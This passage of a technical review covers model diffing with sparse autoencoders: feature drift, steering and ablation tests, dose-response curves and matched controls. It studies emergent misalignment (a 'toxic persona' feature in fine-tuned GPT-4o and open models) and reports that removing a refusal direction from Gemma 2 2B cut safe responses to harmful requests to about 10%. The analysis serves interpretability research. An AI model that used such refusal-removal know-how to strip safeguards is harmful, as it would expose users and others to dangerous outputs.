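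When much of the useful information is in the error, a researcher can conclude less from the list of features as a whole. A dangerous change may be in the error even if no candidate feature looks dangerous. If ten features together seem to explain a behaviour, the error may also produce that behaviour without them. The follow-up to this study found that a difference SAE leaves much less out. On the same two models, the difference SAE's reconstruction removed 88% of the divergence and its error removed 30%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error each removed about 60%. The difference SAE explained 82% of the variance of the differences, so some of the variance it missed probably had little influence on behaviour.

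A causal test of a single feature depends much less on the quality of the whole dictionary, so it can be sound even when reconstruction is mediocre. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) audits image generators from which developers have tried to erase a concept. The auditors train an SAE on the original model only, read a feature's value there, and write it into the edited model, leaving the reconstruction error untouched. In one test case, they degraded the dictionary from 78% of variance explained to 47%, and the edited model recovered the concept equally well. The intervention adds only the chosen direction, so errors in the other features hardly affect it.

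### Whether an SAE trained on the base model is enough

Reusing the base model's SAE is the diffing method that takes the least compute, but it works only if the old dictionary can represent what fine-tuning changed. In an encouraging early test, Kissane and colleagues put an SAE trained on base Mistral-7B into the chat version. The loss was almost the same as with an SAE trained on the chat model, although the base SAE needed more active features. They found similar results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B but not for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually far apart. They also excluded activations with extremely large norms, which the SAEs reconstructed very badly. These came from less than 1% of tokens, mostly beginning-of-text markers and newlines. Because much of a chat model's behaviour depends on template tokens, excluding even a few special tokens may matter.

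Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested the idea more widely, on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and at three depths in each. Their base SAEs had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised FVU by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. This gap may be an underestimate, because the chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as many tokens. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data.

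They explain the good fit by feature drift, in which fine-tuning makes existing features active in new places instead of creating new ones. To rule out the simpler explanation that the two models' activations are nearly identical, they looked only at tokens on which the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these they calculated an explained ratio, which divides the SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the two models:

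$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2}.$$

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The SAE had captured something specific to the chat model. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning had reassigned features.

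However, the choice of tokens favours the base SAE. If it leaves a squared error of 0.1 on activations of length 1, the ratio of that error to the squared distance between the models depends on how similar their activations are. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.5. The ratio rises to 1.25 at a similarity of 0.96, where the squared distance is 0.08, and to 5 at 0.99, where it is 0.02. On the more than 80% of tokens where the models are closer together, the same SAE could easily have an error larger than the difference it is supposed to explain.

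Low overlap between active features is also hard to interpret on its own. In the Gemma 3 1B experiments of *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the similarity between the base SAE's feature activations before and after training fell as low as 0.557, while the similarity between the underlying activations was 0.96. The SAE may have detected a real change that the raw comparison misses, but a small shift can also push many features across their activation thresholds without changing which concepts are present. Adding random vectors of the same size as the shift to the base activations would show how much of the drop comes from these threshold crossings.

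Galichin and colleagues give stronger evidence for drift in a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a refusal direction as the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They selected the 64 base SAE features that rose most on harmful instructions, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They then combined each set's decoder vectors to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. The cosine similarity with that direction was 0.51 for the features selected with the chat model and 0.34 for those selected with the base model. The two sets shared only five features.

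The direction built from the chat selection matched the true refusal direction poorly, but it was enough to control the behaviour. Removing it while the chat model was running reduced the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%, as did removing the true refusal direction. Removing the direction built from the base selection reduced the share only to about 70%. Adding the chat-selection direction made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the base-selection direction. The base dictionary thus contained features that chat training had put to use for refusal. But a cosine similarity of 0.51 corresponds to only 26% of the true direction's squared length, so this result does not establish that old features account for the whole change.

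### How far the evidence conflicts

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* reaches almost the opposite conclusion. The study trained four LoRA adapters of different ranks on Gemma 2 9B, using 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, and passed the activation differences $\Delta h$ through the base model's pretrained SAEs at six layers. It then divided the length of the reconstruction error by the length of the difference. The base SAEs scored between 1.13 and 2.46, worse than the 1 that a dictionary returning only zeros would score. New SAEs trained on the differences scored between 0.34 and 0.65 on held-out examples, which means they missed between about 12% and 43% of the squared length.

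The difference SAEs clearly found regularities in what the adapters changed. The base SAEs' failure is much weaker evidence, because the study tested them on the differences alone, although they had learned to reconstruct whole activations. The toy dictionary from the beginning, with decoder vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.6,-0.8)$, reconstructs a base activation of $(2,1)$ and a fine-tuned activation of $(1,1)$ perfectly, so subtracting the reconstructions gives the exact difference. But if the input is the difference itself, $(-1,0)$, the encoder cannot give the first feature a negative value to represent its weakening. It activates the third feature at 0.6 instead and returns $(-0.36,-0.48)$, which misses the difference by 80% of its length.

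Real SAEs also have a decoder bias fitted to whole activations. The bias cancels when a researcher subtracts one reconstruction from another, but it distorts the reconstruction when the SAE is given only the difference. In the LoRA study, the error was largest in layer 5, where the differences were shortest, which is consistent with this distortion.

The study also compared decoder vectors. For each feature of the difference SAEs, it found the most similar feature in the base dictionary, and the median cosine similarity was about 0.066. The study treats zero as the value expected by chance, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would also have a similarity of about 0.066. The median match is therefore no better than chance. This could mean that the adapters use new directions, but it would also happen if training had barely moved many decoder vectors from their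 random starting values. A count of dead features would help distinguish these explanations. Two SAEs trained on the same model can also differ considerably, and the study acknowledges that it lacks a comparison between two base SAEs.

| | Galichin and colleagues | *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Full chat training by the developers | Small LoRA adapters |
| Input to the base SAE | The whole chat activation | The difference alone |
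| Error compared with | The variance of the activations, or the distance between the models on the most changed tokens | The length of the difference |
| Main result | FVU 7–9% worse | Error longer than the difference |

The numbers are compatible. If the difference between the models is only a few per cent of the variance, a base SAE can miss most of it and still lose only a few per cent of the variance when applied to the fine-tuned model. The disagreement is over whether fine-tuning recombines old features or adds new structure. Neither number measures fidelity to the difference, as defined above. To calculate that, a researcher would encode each model's whole activation with the base SAE, subtract one reconstruction from the other and compare the result with the actual difference. Adding the reconstructed difference to the base activations, as in the hybrid experiment, would then show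 whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

That behavioural test was not possible for the LoRA adapters, because they left the model's outputs on test prompts unchanged. The refusal experiment is therefore still the better evidence about behaviour, and it supports the base SAE for at least one behaviour that chat training strengthened. For a change that might be new, training the base SAE a little further on the fine-tuned model takes much less training than a new SAE. Kissane and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B with 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new SAE. The result was about as accurate as the new SAE, used fewer active features and no longer required them to exclude the extreme activations. They did not check whether its features were still interpretable.

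## Whether changing the feature changes behaviour

A feature can be absent from the base model, fit its label and come from an accurate dictionary, yet have no effect on what the fine-tuned model writes. To test for an effect, researchers add or remove the feature while the model runs and measure how often the behaviour occurs.

### Sufficiency, necessity and the cause of the change

A feature is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it makes the model behave that way, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. Both usually hold only in part, so it helps to measure them as effects. If $B$ is the share of responses that show the behaviour, then

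$$S = B(\text{base, feature added}) - B(\text{base}),$$

$$N = B(\text{fine-tuned}) - B(\text{fine-tuned, feature removed}).$$

Suppose that 2% of the base model's responses and 30% of the fine-tuned model's responses flatter the user, a change of 28 points. Adding a feature to the base model raises its flattery rate to 24%, so $S$ is 22 points, or 79% of the change. Removing the same feature from the fine-tuned model lowers its rate to 20%, so $N$ is 10 points, or 36%. The two percentages need not match or add up to 100%. In this example, the fine-tuned model probably still flatters users after the feature is removed because other features can produce flattery too.

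Neither effect shows that fine-tuning produced the behaviour by strengthening this feature, because fine-tuning may have produced it another way. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a successful steering vector as a control handle, which may be only one of many that work. A researcher needs further evidence to claim that the direction is part of the model's own computation, for example that it has the same effect on other kinds of text.

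### Adding and removing the feature in each model

Researchers can add or remove the feature in either the base or the fine-tuned model, which gives four possible experiments.

| Experiment | If the behaviour changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Add to the base model | The base model could already turn this direction into the behaviour | The dose may be wrong, or the behaviour may need something that fine-tuning added |
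| Remove from the base model | The base model already relied on the feature | The feature may be inactive there, or the base model may rarely show the behaviour anyway |
| Add to the fine-tuned model | The fine-tuned model responds to the direction | The feature may detect a concept without promoting it, or the behaviour may already be at its maximum |
| Remove from the fine-tuned model | The behaviour depends on the feature | The feature may play no role, or other parts of the model may compensate |

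Steering the base model changes its activations at one layer but not its weights. If the behaviour appears, the base model's later layers must have produced it from the changed activations, so the direction was usable before fine-tuning. This does not show that the base model ever uses the direction without steering. A feature can pass Latent Scaling, with no component along its direction in the base activations, and still steer the base model. Fine-tuning would then have supplied a signal that the base model could already respond to.

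The reverse also happens. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same reasoning texts. For each model, they took the average activation about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack and subtracted the average over all sampled positions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

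Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much as adding its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. Fine-tuning therefore created a new response to a direction that already existed. A researcher who had steered only the base model might have concluded that the direction was unrelated to backtracking.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking in these experiments by counting the words "wait" and "hmm", so a direction that only made such words more likely would also have passed this test. However, they found that the base model's direction does not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but". The direction is also active in many contexts where no backtracking follows, which suggests that it is only one part of the mechanism.

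A removal test that shows little effect is hard to interpret because models can compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) named this compensation and reported it in experiments on factual recall, where later components made up for an ablated one. The more important a component was, the more likely the model was to withstand its removal, so ablation can understate a component's role. The paper left open whether individual features show the same effect, but a small $N$ is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant unless the researcher has looked for compensation.

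### Dose-response curves

The effect of an intervention also depends on its strength. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats even ordinary ablations as doses whose size depends on the data. Setting a feature to zero is a larger intervention on a token where its activation was 8 than on one where it was 1. In steering, the researcher chooses the dose, and testing only one can make a powerful feature look useless or harmful. Testing several gives a dose-response curve, which plots the behaviour against steering strength.

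The curve is often shaped like an inverted U. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steer Gemma 2 with a feature for hair as it continues the words "She saw a". At a low dose the model writes about a woman in the distance, as it would without steering. At a medium dose it writes about a girl whose hair is a mess, and at a high dose it repeats the word "hair".

*Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the collapse by assuming that a model's normal activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, so a large enough dose takes it off the surface and into a region the later layers were not trained on. A collapse at high doses is therefore not evidence against a feature, but a researcher who tests only high doses may miss the useful range.

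A steady rise over several doses is stronger evidence than one comparison. If steering had no effect, the scores at five doses would fall in the predicted order by chance only once in 120 times. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for features that control personality traits and tested each at doses from −5 to 5. They kept only features that changed the trait steadily across this range. Some features strongly associated with a trait in the input had little effect on the output.

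Arad and colleagues studied this mismatch by giving each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder vector most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on these tokens. The output score measures how much strongly amplifying the feature raises the probability of the highest-ranked of these tokens. Few features scored high on both. In the first half of the model, most features had high input scores and almost no effect on the output, while in the last third the pattern reversed.

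One early feature was active on the word "primary", but steering with it at medium strength did not make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature's label can therefore be accurate even if the feature fails a steering test. Filtering out features with low output scores roughly doubled Arad and colleagues' measure of steering success. But the output score only covers features that promote particular words, so it may miss a feature that controls a broad behaviour such as malice.

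Doses from different papers are rarely comparable. Zhang and colleagues multiply the decoder vector by the feature's highest activation during training, so a dose of 1 is the largest value the feature normally reaches. OpenAI's persona study measures the dose relative to the typical length of an activation at the layer. Other studies multiply the decoder vector by a number, so the size of the intervention depends on the vector's length.

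### OpenAI's persona features

The study by Wang and colleagues, which found the "toxic persona" feature, is the best-known use of these tests in model diffing. In that study, GPT-4o developed malicious behaviour that researchers call emergent misalignment. Steering with all 2.1 million SAE features would have been impractical because each test requires sampling and grading many responses, so the researchers first used the increase in activation to narrow the set to 1,000.

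They ranked the features on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, averaging over nine models fine-tuned on different bad datasets. Then they added each of the 1,000 features to the original GPT-4o at a strength of 0.4. For the 40 with the largest effect, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest that met their 10% limit on incoherent responses. The study focused on the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding any of them raised misalignment in the original model, and steering with negative strengths lowered it in the fine-tuned models.

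The first result is good evidence of sufficiency, although some of the scores are probably too high. Wang and colleagues chose the top-scoring features on the same prompts they used to report the effects, so features that scored well by luck had an advantage. The second result is weaker evidence of necessity than ablation would be. Negative steering pushes the model away from a feature on every token, even where the feature is inactive. It could suppress malice by making the model unusually polite, even if the feature had not caused the malice.

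Several observations support the label of the toxic persona feature. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations, it activates on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. In random pairs of prompts, its peak activation was higher for such a jailbreak than for a harmless prompt 96% of the time, and higher than for another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. When the researchers added the feature to GPT-4o, the model answered in the style of a comically evil character.

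The SAE had already learned this feature from the pretrained GPT-4o, so fine-tuning amplified the feature rather than creating it. Steering the original chat model with the feature produced malicious answers, so the feature could already affect behaviour before fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the model learned many characters from its pre-training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the unpleasant ones.

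Steering with a single feature could produce a high misalignment score, but no single feature reproduced everything that fine-tuning had changed. Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, whereas adding a satire feature did produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues scored the models on several kinds of misbehaviour, and no fine-tuned model had the same profile as a model steered with one feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a replication on four open models, that the features that best induce a behaviour are not always the best at suppressing it.

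The first filter can miss important features, because the largest changes in activation need not cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced it with an estimate of each feature's causal role. They ask how much less likely a given response would become if they moved the activation $a$ to its average value $\bar a$ along the feature's decoder vector $d$. If $g$ is the gradient of the response's loss, which shows how the loss responds to small changes in the activation, then the rise in loss is approximately

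$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\bigl((a - \bar a) \cdot d\bigr).$$

If a feature has $g \cdot d = -2$ and its component is exactly average on the prompt, $\delta$ is 0. Adding this feature could easily produce the response, but the feature did not produce it here. A feature with $g \cdot d = -0.5$ and a component 3 above average has a $\delta$ of 1.5, so it probably contributed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these estimates over prompts and took the difference between misaligned and aligned responses to the same prompt.

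The 100 features with the largest attribution differences had a larger average effect on misalignment than the 100 with the largest activation differences, and more of them could steer a model towards or away from it. One of them, labelled "provocative", increased misalignment by 53%, more than any other feature in either list. The attribution estimate is only reliable where the gradient stays roughly constant, so steering is still needed to confirm it.

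Fine-tuning also weakened some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* covers the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. Adding some of them back to the misaligned models restored good behaviour. The strongest of these is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's responses. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model.

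If losing the assistant features were enough to cause misalignment, steering the original model away from them should have misaligned it. For many of the best ones, doing so had little effect. They seem to protect against misalignment, so losing them matters mainly when something else is pushing the model towards malice. Testing only the fine-tuned model would not have revealed this difference between the assistant features and the toxic persona.

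### What reinforcement learning strengthened in a small maths model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of test to another form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates itself. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems and rewarded an answer only if the number was correct and appeared inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags.

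The Fixed-SAE Track method trains one SAE on activations pooled from the base model and all the saved stages of training. Each feature therefore keeps the same direction throughout. The dictionary can also include concepts that appear only later, unlike that of an SAE trained on the base model alone. The main SAE has 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time, and covers layer 27 of a 28-layer model. It left more than half of the variance unexplained, so it may have missed important changes.

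The features that strengthened most were active on arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the breaks between steps. Features for the objects and units in the problems weakened. This suggested that training had mainly changed how the model laid out its answers. To test this, Du and colleagues steered the base model with all the strengthened features at once, adding their decoder vectors at the same dose $\alpha$.

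They scored every answer in three ways. Strict accuracy requires the correct number inside the wrapper, lenient accuracy requires only the correct number, and the tag rate is the share of answers with a valid wrapper, whether or not the number is correct.

| Condition | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 5$ | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
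| Steered, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 15$ | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 20$ | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At a dose of 10, steering raised strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.192, slightly above the trained model's 0.175. Steering along random directions did not produce the same peak. The confidence intervals match a test of 120 problems, so the base model solved 6 by the strict standard, the steered model 23 and the trained model 21. The difference between 23 and 21 could easily be due to chance. At a dose of 20, the model broke down and solved none.

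Most of the gain in strict accuracy came from the steered model using the tags more often. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the tag rate, and would be exactly that if correct and incorrect answers were equally likely to have tags. The product is $0.275 \times 0.092 = 0.025$ for the base model and $0.333 \times 0.600 = 0.200$ for the steered model. Changing only the tag rate would have raised it to $0.275 \times 0.600 = 0.165$, which accounts for 80% of the increase. The rise in lenient accuracy, from 33 correct answers to 40, is too small to show that steering improved the model's arithmetic. In one example, the base model correctly reached 7 but left out the tags, while the trained model did almost the same calculation and included them.

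In an earlier version of the analysis, Du and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that steering with these features seemed useless or harmful. They had graded answers only by the lenient standard and used very high doses, and both choices could hide the benefit of steering. In the table, lenient accuracy hardly changes at a dose of 10, because the lenient standard does not count the formatting that steering improves, and it falls almost to zero at a dose of 20.

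The steering result suggests that the training mostly brought out ability the model already had. Du and colleagues found further support for this in another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They took 29 problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, that the model had answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each. Some of these successes may have been luck, since a model can reach the correct number through faulty reasoning.

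Training for a further 2,000 steps had a larger effect. Lenient accuracy was then 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the base model, and the tag rate was 0.983. The conclusion about formatting therefore applies to the short training run, not to reinforcement learning in general.

### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

Du and colleagues also looked for features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. They selected a small set that met four conditions: the features were active on the base model's rare correct answers, distinguished hard maths problems from trivial ones, had become more active on four maths benchmarks, and dominated the later part of the model's answers. For comparison, they chose a set of formatting features.

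Removing the arithmetic set from the trained model reduced its lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on the harder MATH-500. Removing the formatting set changed accuracy by at most 0.008, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Without the arithmetic features, the model still wrote answers that looked carefully worked, but it used the wrong numbers and made mistakes in the intermediate steps.

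The damage was also specific. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.02, and scores on logical deduction and science questions barely changed. The arithmetic features were active on the logical deduction problems, but the model clearly did not depend on them there. The comparison with the formatting set is less informative because lenient grading ignores the wrapper. Removing a set that controlled formatting would look harmless even if it ruined the formatting.

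The size of the arithmetic effect is less certain than its existence. Du and colleagues report a drop on GSM8K each time, but it was 0.116 in this test, 0.300 in their comparison across subjects, and 0.34 to 0.37 across four training algorithms. They used more than one evaluation protocol, which may explain the difference.

Adding a constant amount of the arithmetic features to the base model did not reproduce the accuracy gain from training. Holding the features at a chosen activation worked slightly better, but the best setting raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 for training.

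A feature can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it. Arithmetic may require these features together with others that the base model lacks or uses differently. Removing any one of the required features would then break arithmetic, even though adding only these features to the base model would not produce it.

The way researchers add a feature can also hide its role. A calculation needs different information at each step, such as which numbers to multiply and what to carry, so the arithmetic features may have to rise and fall with the steps. A constant value contains no information about the problem. Du and colleagues observed that the features stay active throughout the trained model's answers but fade in the base model. Holding the features at a fixed level prevented this fading but gave only a small improvement, so fading cannot be the whole explanation. Adding the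 features at layer 27 is also too late to change the calculation behind the current token, because the model has already done most of its computation for that token.

A feature can also be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, if the model can produce that behaviour in other ways. In a separate comparison, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the trained model's 0.760. On MATH-500, the examples closed only about a third of the gap between the two models. Where examples can bring out the same ability as steering a feature, successful steering does not show that the feature is the only way to bring it out.

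These causal results come from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters also had stronger formatting features after training, but ablation tests on these models were inconclusive about whether the features affect behaviour.

### Whether fine-tuning worked through the feature

To show that fine-tuning produced a behaviour by strengthening a feature, researchers need evidence about training itself. Wang and colleagues measured how steering affected the original model's loss on the fine-tuning data. Adding the toxic persona feature lowered the loss on every dataset of bad advice and raised it on almost every dataset of good advice. Strengthening the feature would therefore have helped the model fit the bad examples, which is a reason to expect training to strengthen it. This does not prove that training did so, because changes to other features could also have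 lowered the loss.

Another check is to add about as much of the feature as fine-tuning did. If strengthening the feature caused the behaviour, this should have a noticeable effect. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, made a similar comparison in a Qwen model and a Llama model, asking whether steering a model towards a task recreates the activations it has when it performs that task normally. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change, and vectors of the natural size did very little. Steering can therefore work by putting the model in a state that it never reaches by itself.

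The same problem can arise in model diffing, although Shih and colleagues did not compare a base model with a fine-tuned one. A study that reports successful steering should also report how the steering strength compares with the feature's increase after fine-tuning. If the behaviour appears only when the feature is increased by 50 times that amount, the change in this feature alone cannot explain it, although many small changes together might.

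The most direct test is to block the direction during training and see whether the behaviour still develops. Nadaf (2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*) did this with a small group of directions instead of a single SAE feature. Before any fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, first after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and then after one that described the speaker as cautious. Nadaf derived the directions from the differences between the activations.

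| Intervention | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Directions added to the original model, five increasing doses | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Removing the directions only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by 36%. An ordinary ablation test would have suggested that the directions had only a modest effect, although misalignment never developed without them. Nadaf could not tell whether the trained model had learned other ways to produce misalignment or whether the later intervention was weaker.

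The result still does not show that fine-tuning spreads misalignment through these directions. When Nadaf removed them during training, the model also failed to learn the bad advice, and its score for following the training data fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may have stopped the model from learning from the data at all, rather than only stopping misalignment from spreading to other topics. Nadaf also prevented the weights that write to the residual stream from changing along these directions. The model then learned the bad advice almost as well as usual, with a score of 0.819, but 26.6% of its responses were misaligned, almost the same as without the restriction. A convincing demonstration would need an intervention that stops misalignment from spreading while still letting the model learn the bad advice.

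## Which controls a causal effect must beat

Adding almost any large vector to a model's activations can change what the model writes, and so can removing almost any feature that is often active. A steering or ablation result therefore supports a particular feature only if it exceeds the result of a matched control. If $E$ is the change in behaviour after an intervention, the useful quantity is the excess effect:

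$$E_{\text{excess}} = E(\text{feature}) - E(\text{control}).$$

In the invented flattery example, steering raised the base model's flattery rate from 2% to 24%, an effect of 22 percentage points. If a control vector of the same length raises the rate to 3%, 21 of those points depend on the feature's direction, but if it raises the rate to 18%, only 6 do. This number depends on the choice of control, because each type tests a different rival explanation.

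| Control | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any disturbance of this size changes the behaviour | Any direction that the model normally uses might do the same |
| Random feature from the dictionary | Any learned feature has this effect | Features that fine-tuning strengthened may have larger effects in general |
| Random feature from the same shifted pool | Any feature that fine-tuning strengthened has this effect | Features of similar meaning that did not shift might work equally well |
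| Feature with the same firing rate | Removing any feature this common does the same damage | The two features may be active on different tokens or at different strengths |
| Placebo set | Removing any group of plausible features has this effect | The placebo may change something that the test does not measure |
| Model fine-tuned on benign data from the same domain | Training on the subject matter alone causes the change | The two datasets may differ in other ways, such as tone |

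Researchers choose the features in a placebo set for a property that should not matter to the behaviour. Du and colleagues, for example, compared formatting features with their arithmetic features. When researchers intervene on several features together, the control must also have the same number of features and a similar combined length, as in the norm-matched triples described in the next section.

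### Random directions are not always inert

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested whether a single direction controls which language a model writes in. At each layer, Srivastav found the main direction of variation that best separated two languages and added a multiple of it to the activations. The control added a random vector of the same length. The table gives the share of Chinese characters in the output of Qwen 3.5-2B.

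| Steering | No intervention | Language direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From English to Chinese | Almost 0 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| From Chinese to English | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

In this model, the random direction had very little effect, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the change of language. But some larger Qwen models drifted substantially towards English under random steering, which may mean that they fall back on English when disturbed. Srivastav found a similar fallback in the small model, where removing the language component at the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176.

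The same problem could affect tests of fine-tuned behaviour. If a chat model tends to refuse when its activations are disturbed, many random directions will seem to cause refusals. Srivastav concludes that researchers should judge a direction against the model's background sensitivity, measured separately for each model and each direction of change.

Random directions are a weak control, even where they have no effect. For a small edit $v$, the change in a model's output is approximately $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with $g$. Qwen 3.5-2B's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so a random vector typically has about one forty-fifth of the effect of the best vector of the same length. A vector of that length with a cosine similarity of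 only 0.1 with $g$ would have more than four times the effect of the random one.

A random feature from the dictionary is a harder control to beat. Its decoder vector follows a pattern that occurs in real activations, so later layers are more likely to respond to it. For steering, the researcher can scale it to the length of the tested vector, but for ablation the size of the intervention depends on how often the feature is active.

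### Matching how often a feature is active

Suppose a candidate feature is active on 10% of tokens and a random feature on 0.1%. Both have decoder vectors of length 1 and an average activation of 4 on the tokens where they are active. Averaged over all tokens, ablating the candidate removes a vector of length 0.4, and ablating the random feature removes one of length 0.004. The candidate could easily have the larger effect just because its ablation removes 100 times as much.

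In the neutrino study, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore compared each removal with the removal of 20 features, or 20 sets of features, with similar firing rates. They measured how far the tested effect $T$ stood out from the control effects:

$$z = \frac{T - \text{mean}(T_{\text{control}})}{\text{sd}(T_{\text{control}})}.$$

To pass, a feature had to reach a $z$ of at least 2 and a minimum effect size, both fixed in advance. The minimum effect size excluded tiny effects that reached the $z$ threshold only because the controls varied even less. For the part of the model that estimates a neutrino's direction, the minimum was an extra error of 0.05°.

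Their best-validated feature, which responds to bright and clean events, failed this test. Removing it changed the direction error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated features with similar firing rates. But removing the feature also affected another part of the model, which estimates how large the direction error will be. That estimate rose by about a third, far more than it did with the controls. A feature can therefore beat its controls for one behaviour and not for another, so each claimed effect needs to be tested separately.

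A few very common features can distort the results from a pool of controls, because removing them damages the whole reconstruction. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested the removal of a pair of features, the controls changed the direction error by a median of 0.024° but a mean of 0.844°. Such outliers can hide a real effect. If 19 controls have an effect of 0.02 and one has an effect of 3, a feature with an effect of 0.5 beats 19 of the 20 controls but has a $z$ of only 0.5. Where appropriate, the team left features active on more than 30% of events out of the pool. Reporting the feature's rank among the controls would also limit the influence of outliers.

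Matching controls on firing rate alone does not equalize the size of the ablation, because one of two equally common features may be much more strongly active. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes tests on small Pythia models in which each feature has three controls matched on both firing rate and mean activation. It also gives an example of a control that was too easy to beat. The features under test made particular tokens 137 to 187 times as likely as usual, while the artificial features meant to imitate them had ratios of only 1.0 to 1.2.

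### A benign fine-tune and random features from the same pool

Vetter and colleagues used two of these controls when they repeated OpenAI's persona experiments on four open chat models. OpenAI had compared each misaligned model with the model before fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues instead fine-tuned each model twice in each of three domains (medicine, law and security), once on subtly harmful answers and once on good ones. They ranked features by the difference in mean activation between the two results:

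$$\delta_j = \text{mean}\, f_j(h^{\text{misaligned}}) - \text{mean}\, f_j(h^{\text{benign}}).$$

If medical training strengthens a feature for drug names equally in both models, the two increases cancel and the feature does not become a candidate. But the formula does not show which model changed. Suppose a feature's mean activation is 1.0 before fine-tuning, 1.0 after harmful training and 0.6 after benign training. Its $\delta_j$ is 0.4 because benign training weakened it, while harmful training left it unchanged. Reporting all three values would reveal such cases.

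For each domain, the team kept the 200 features with the largest increases. Most seemed unrelated to alignment and responded to conversation structure or particular tokens. The team read the labels and chose 25 to 39 features per model, 126 in total, mainly for themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. They then steered the aligned models with each feature at several strengths.

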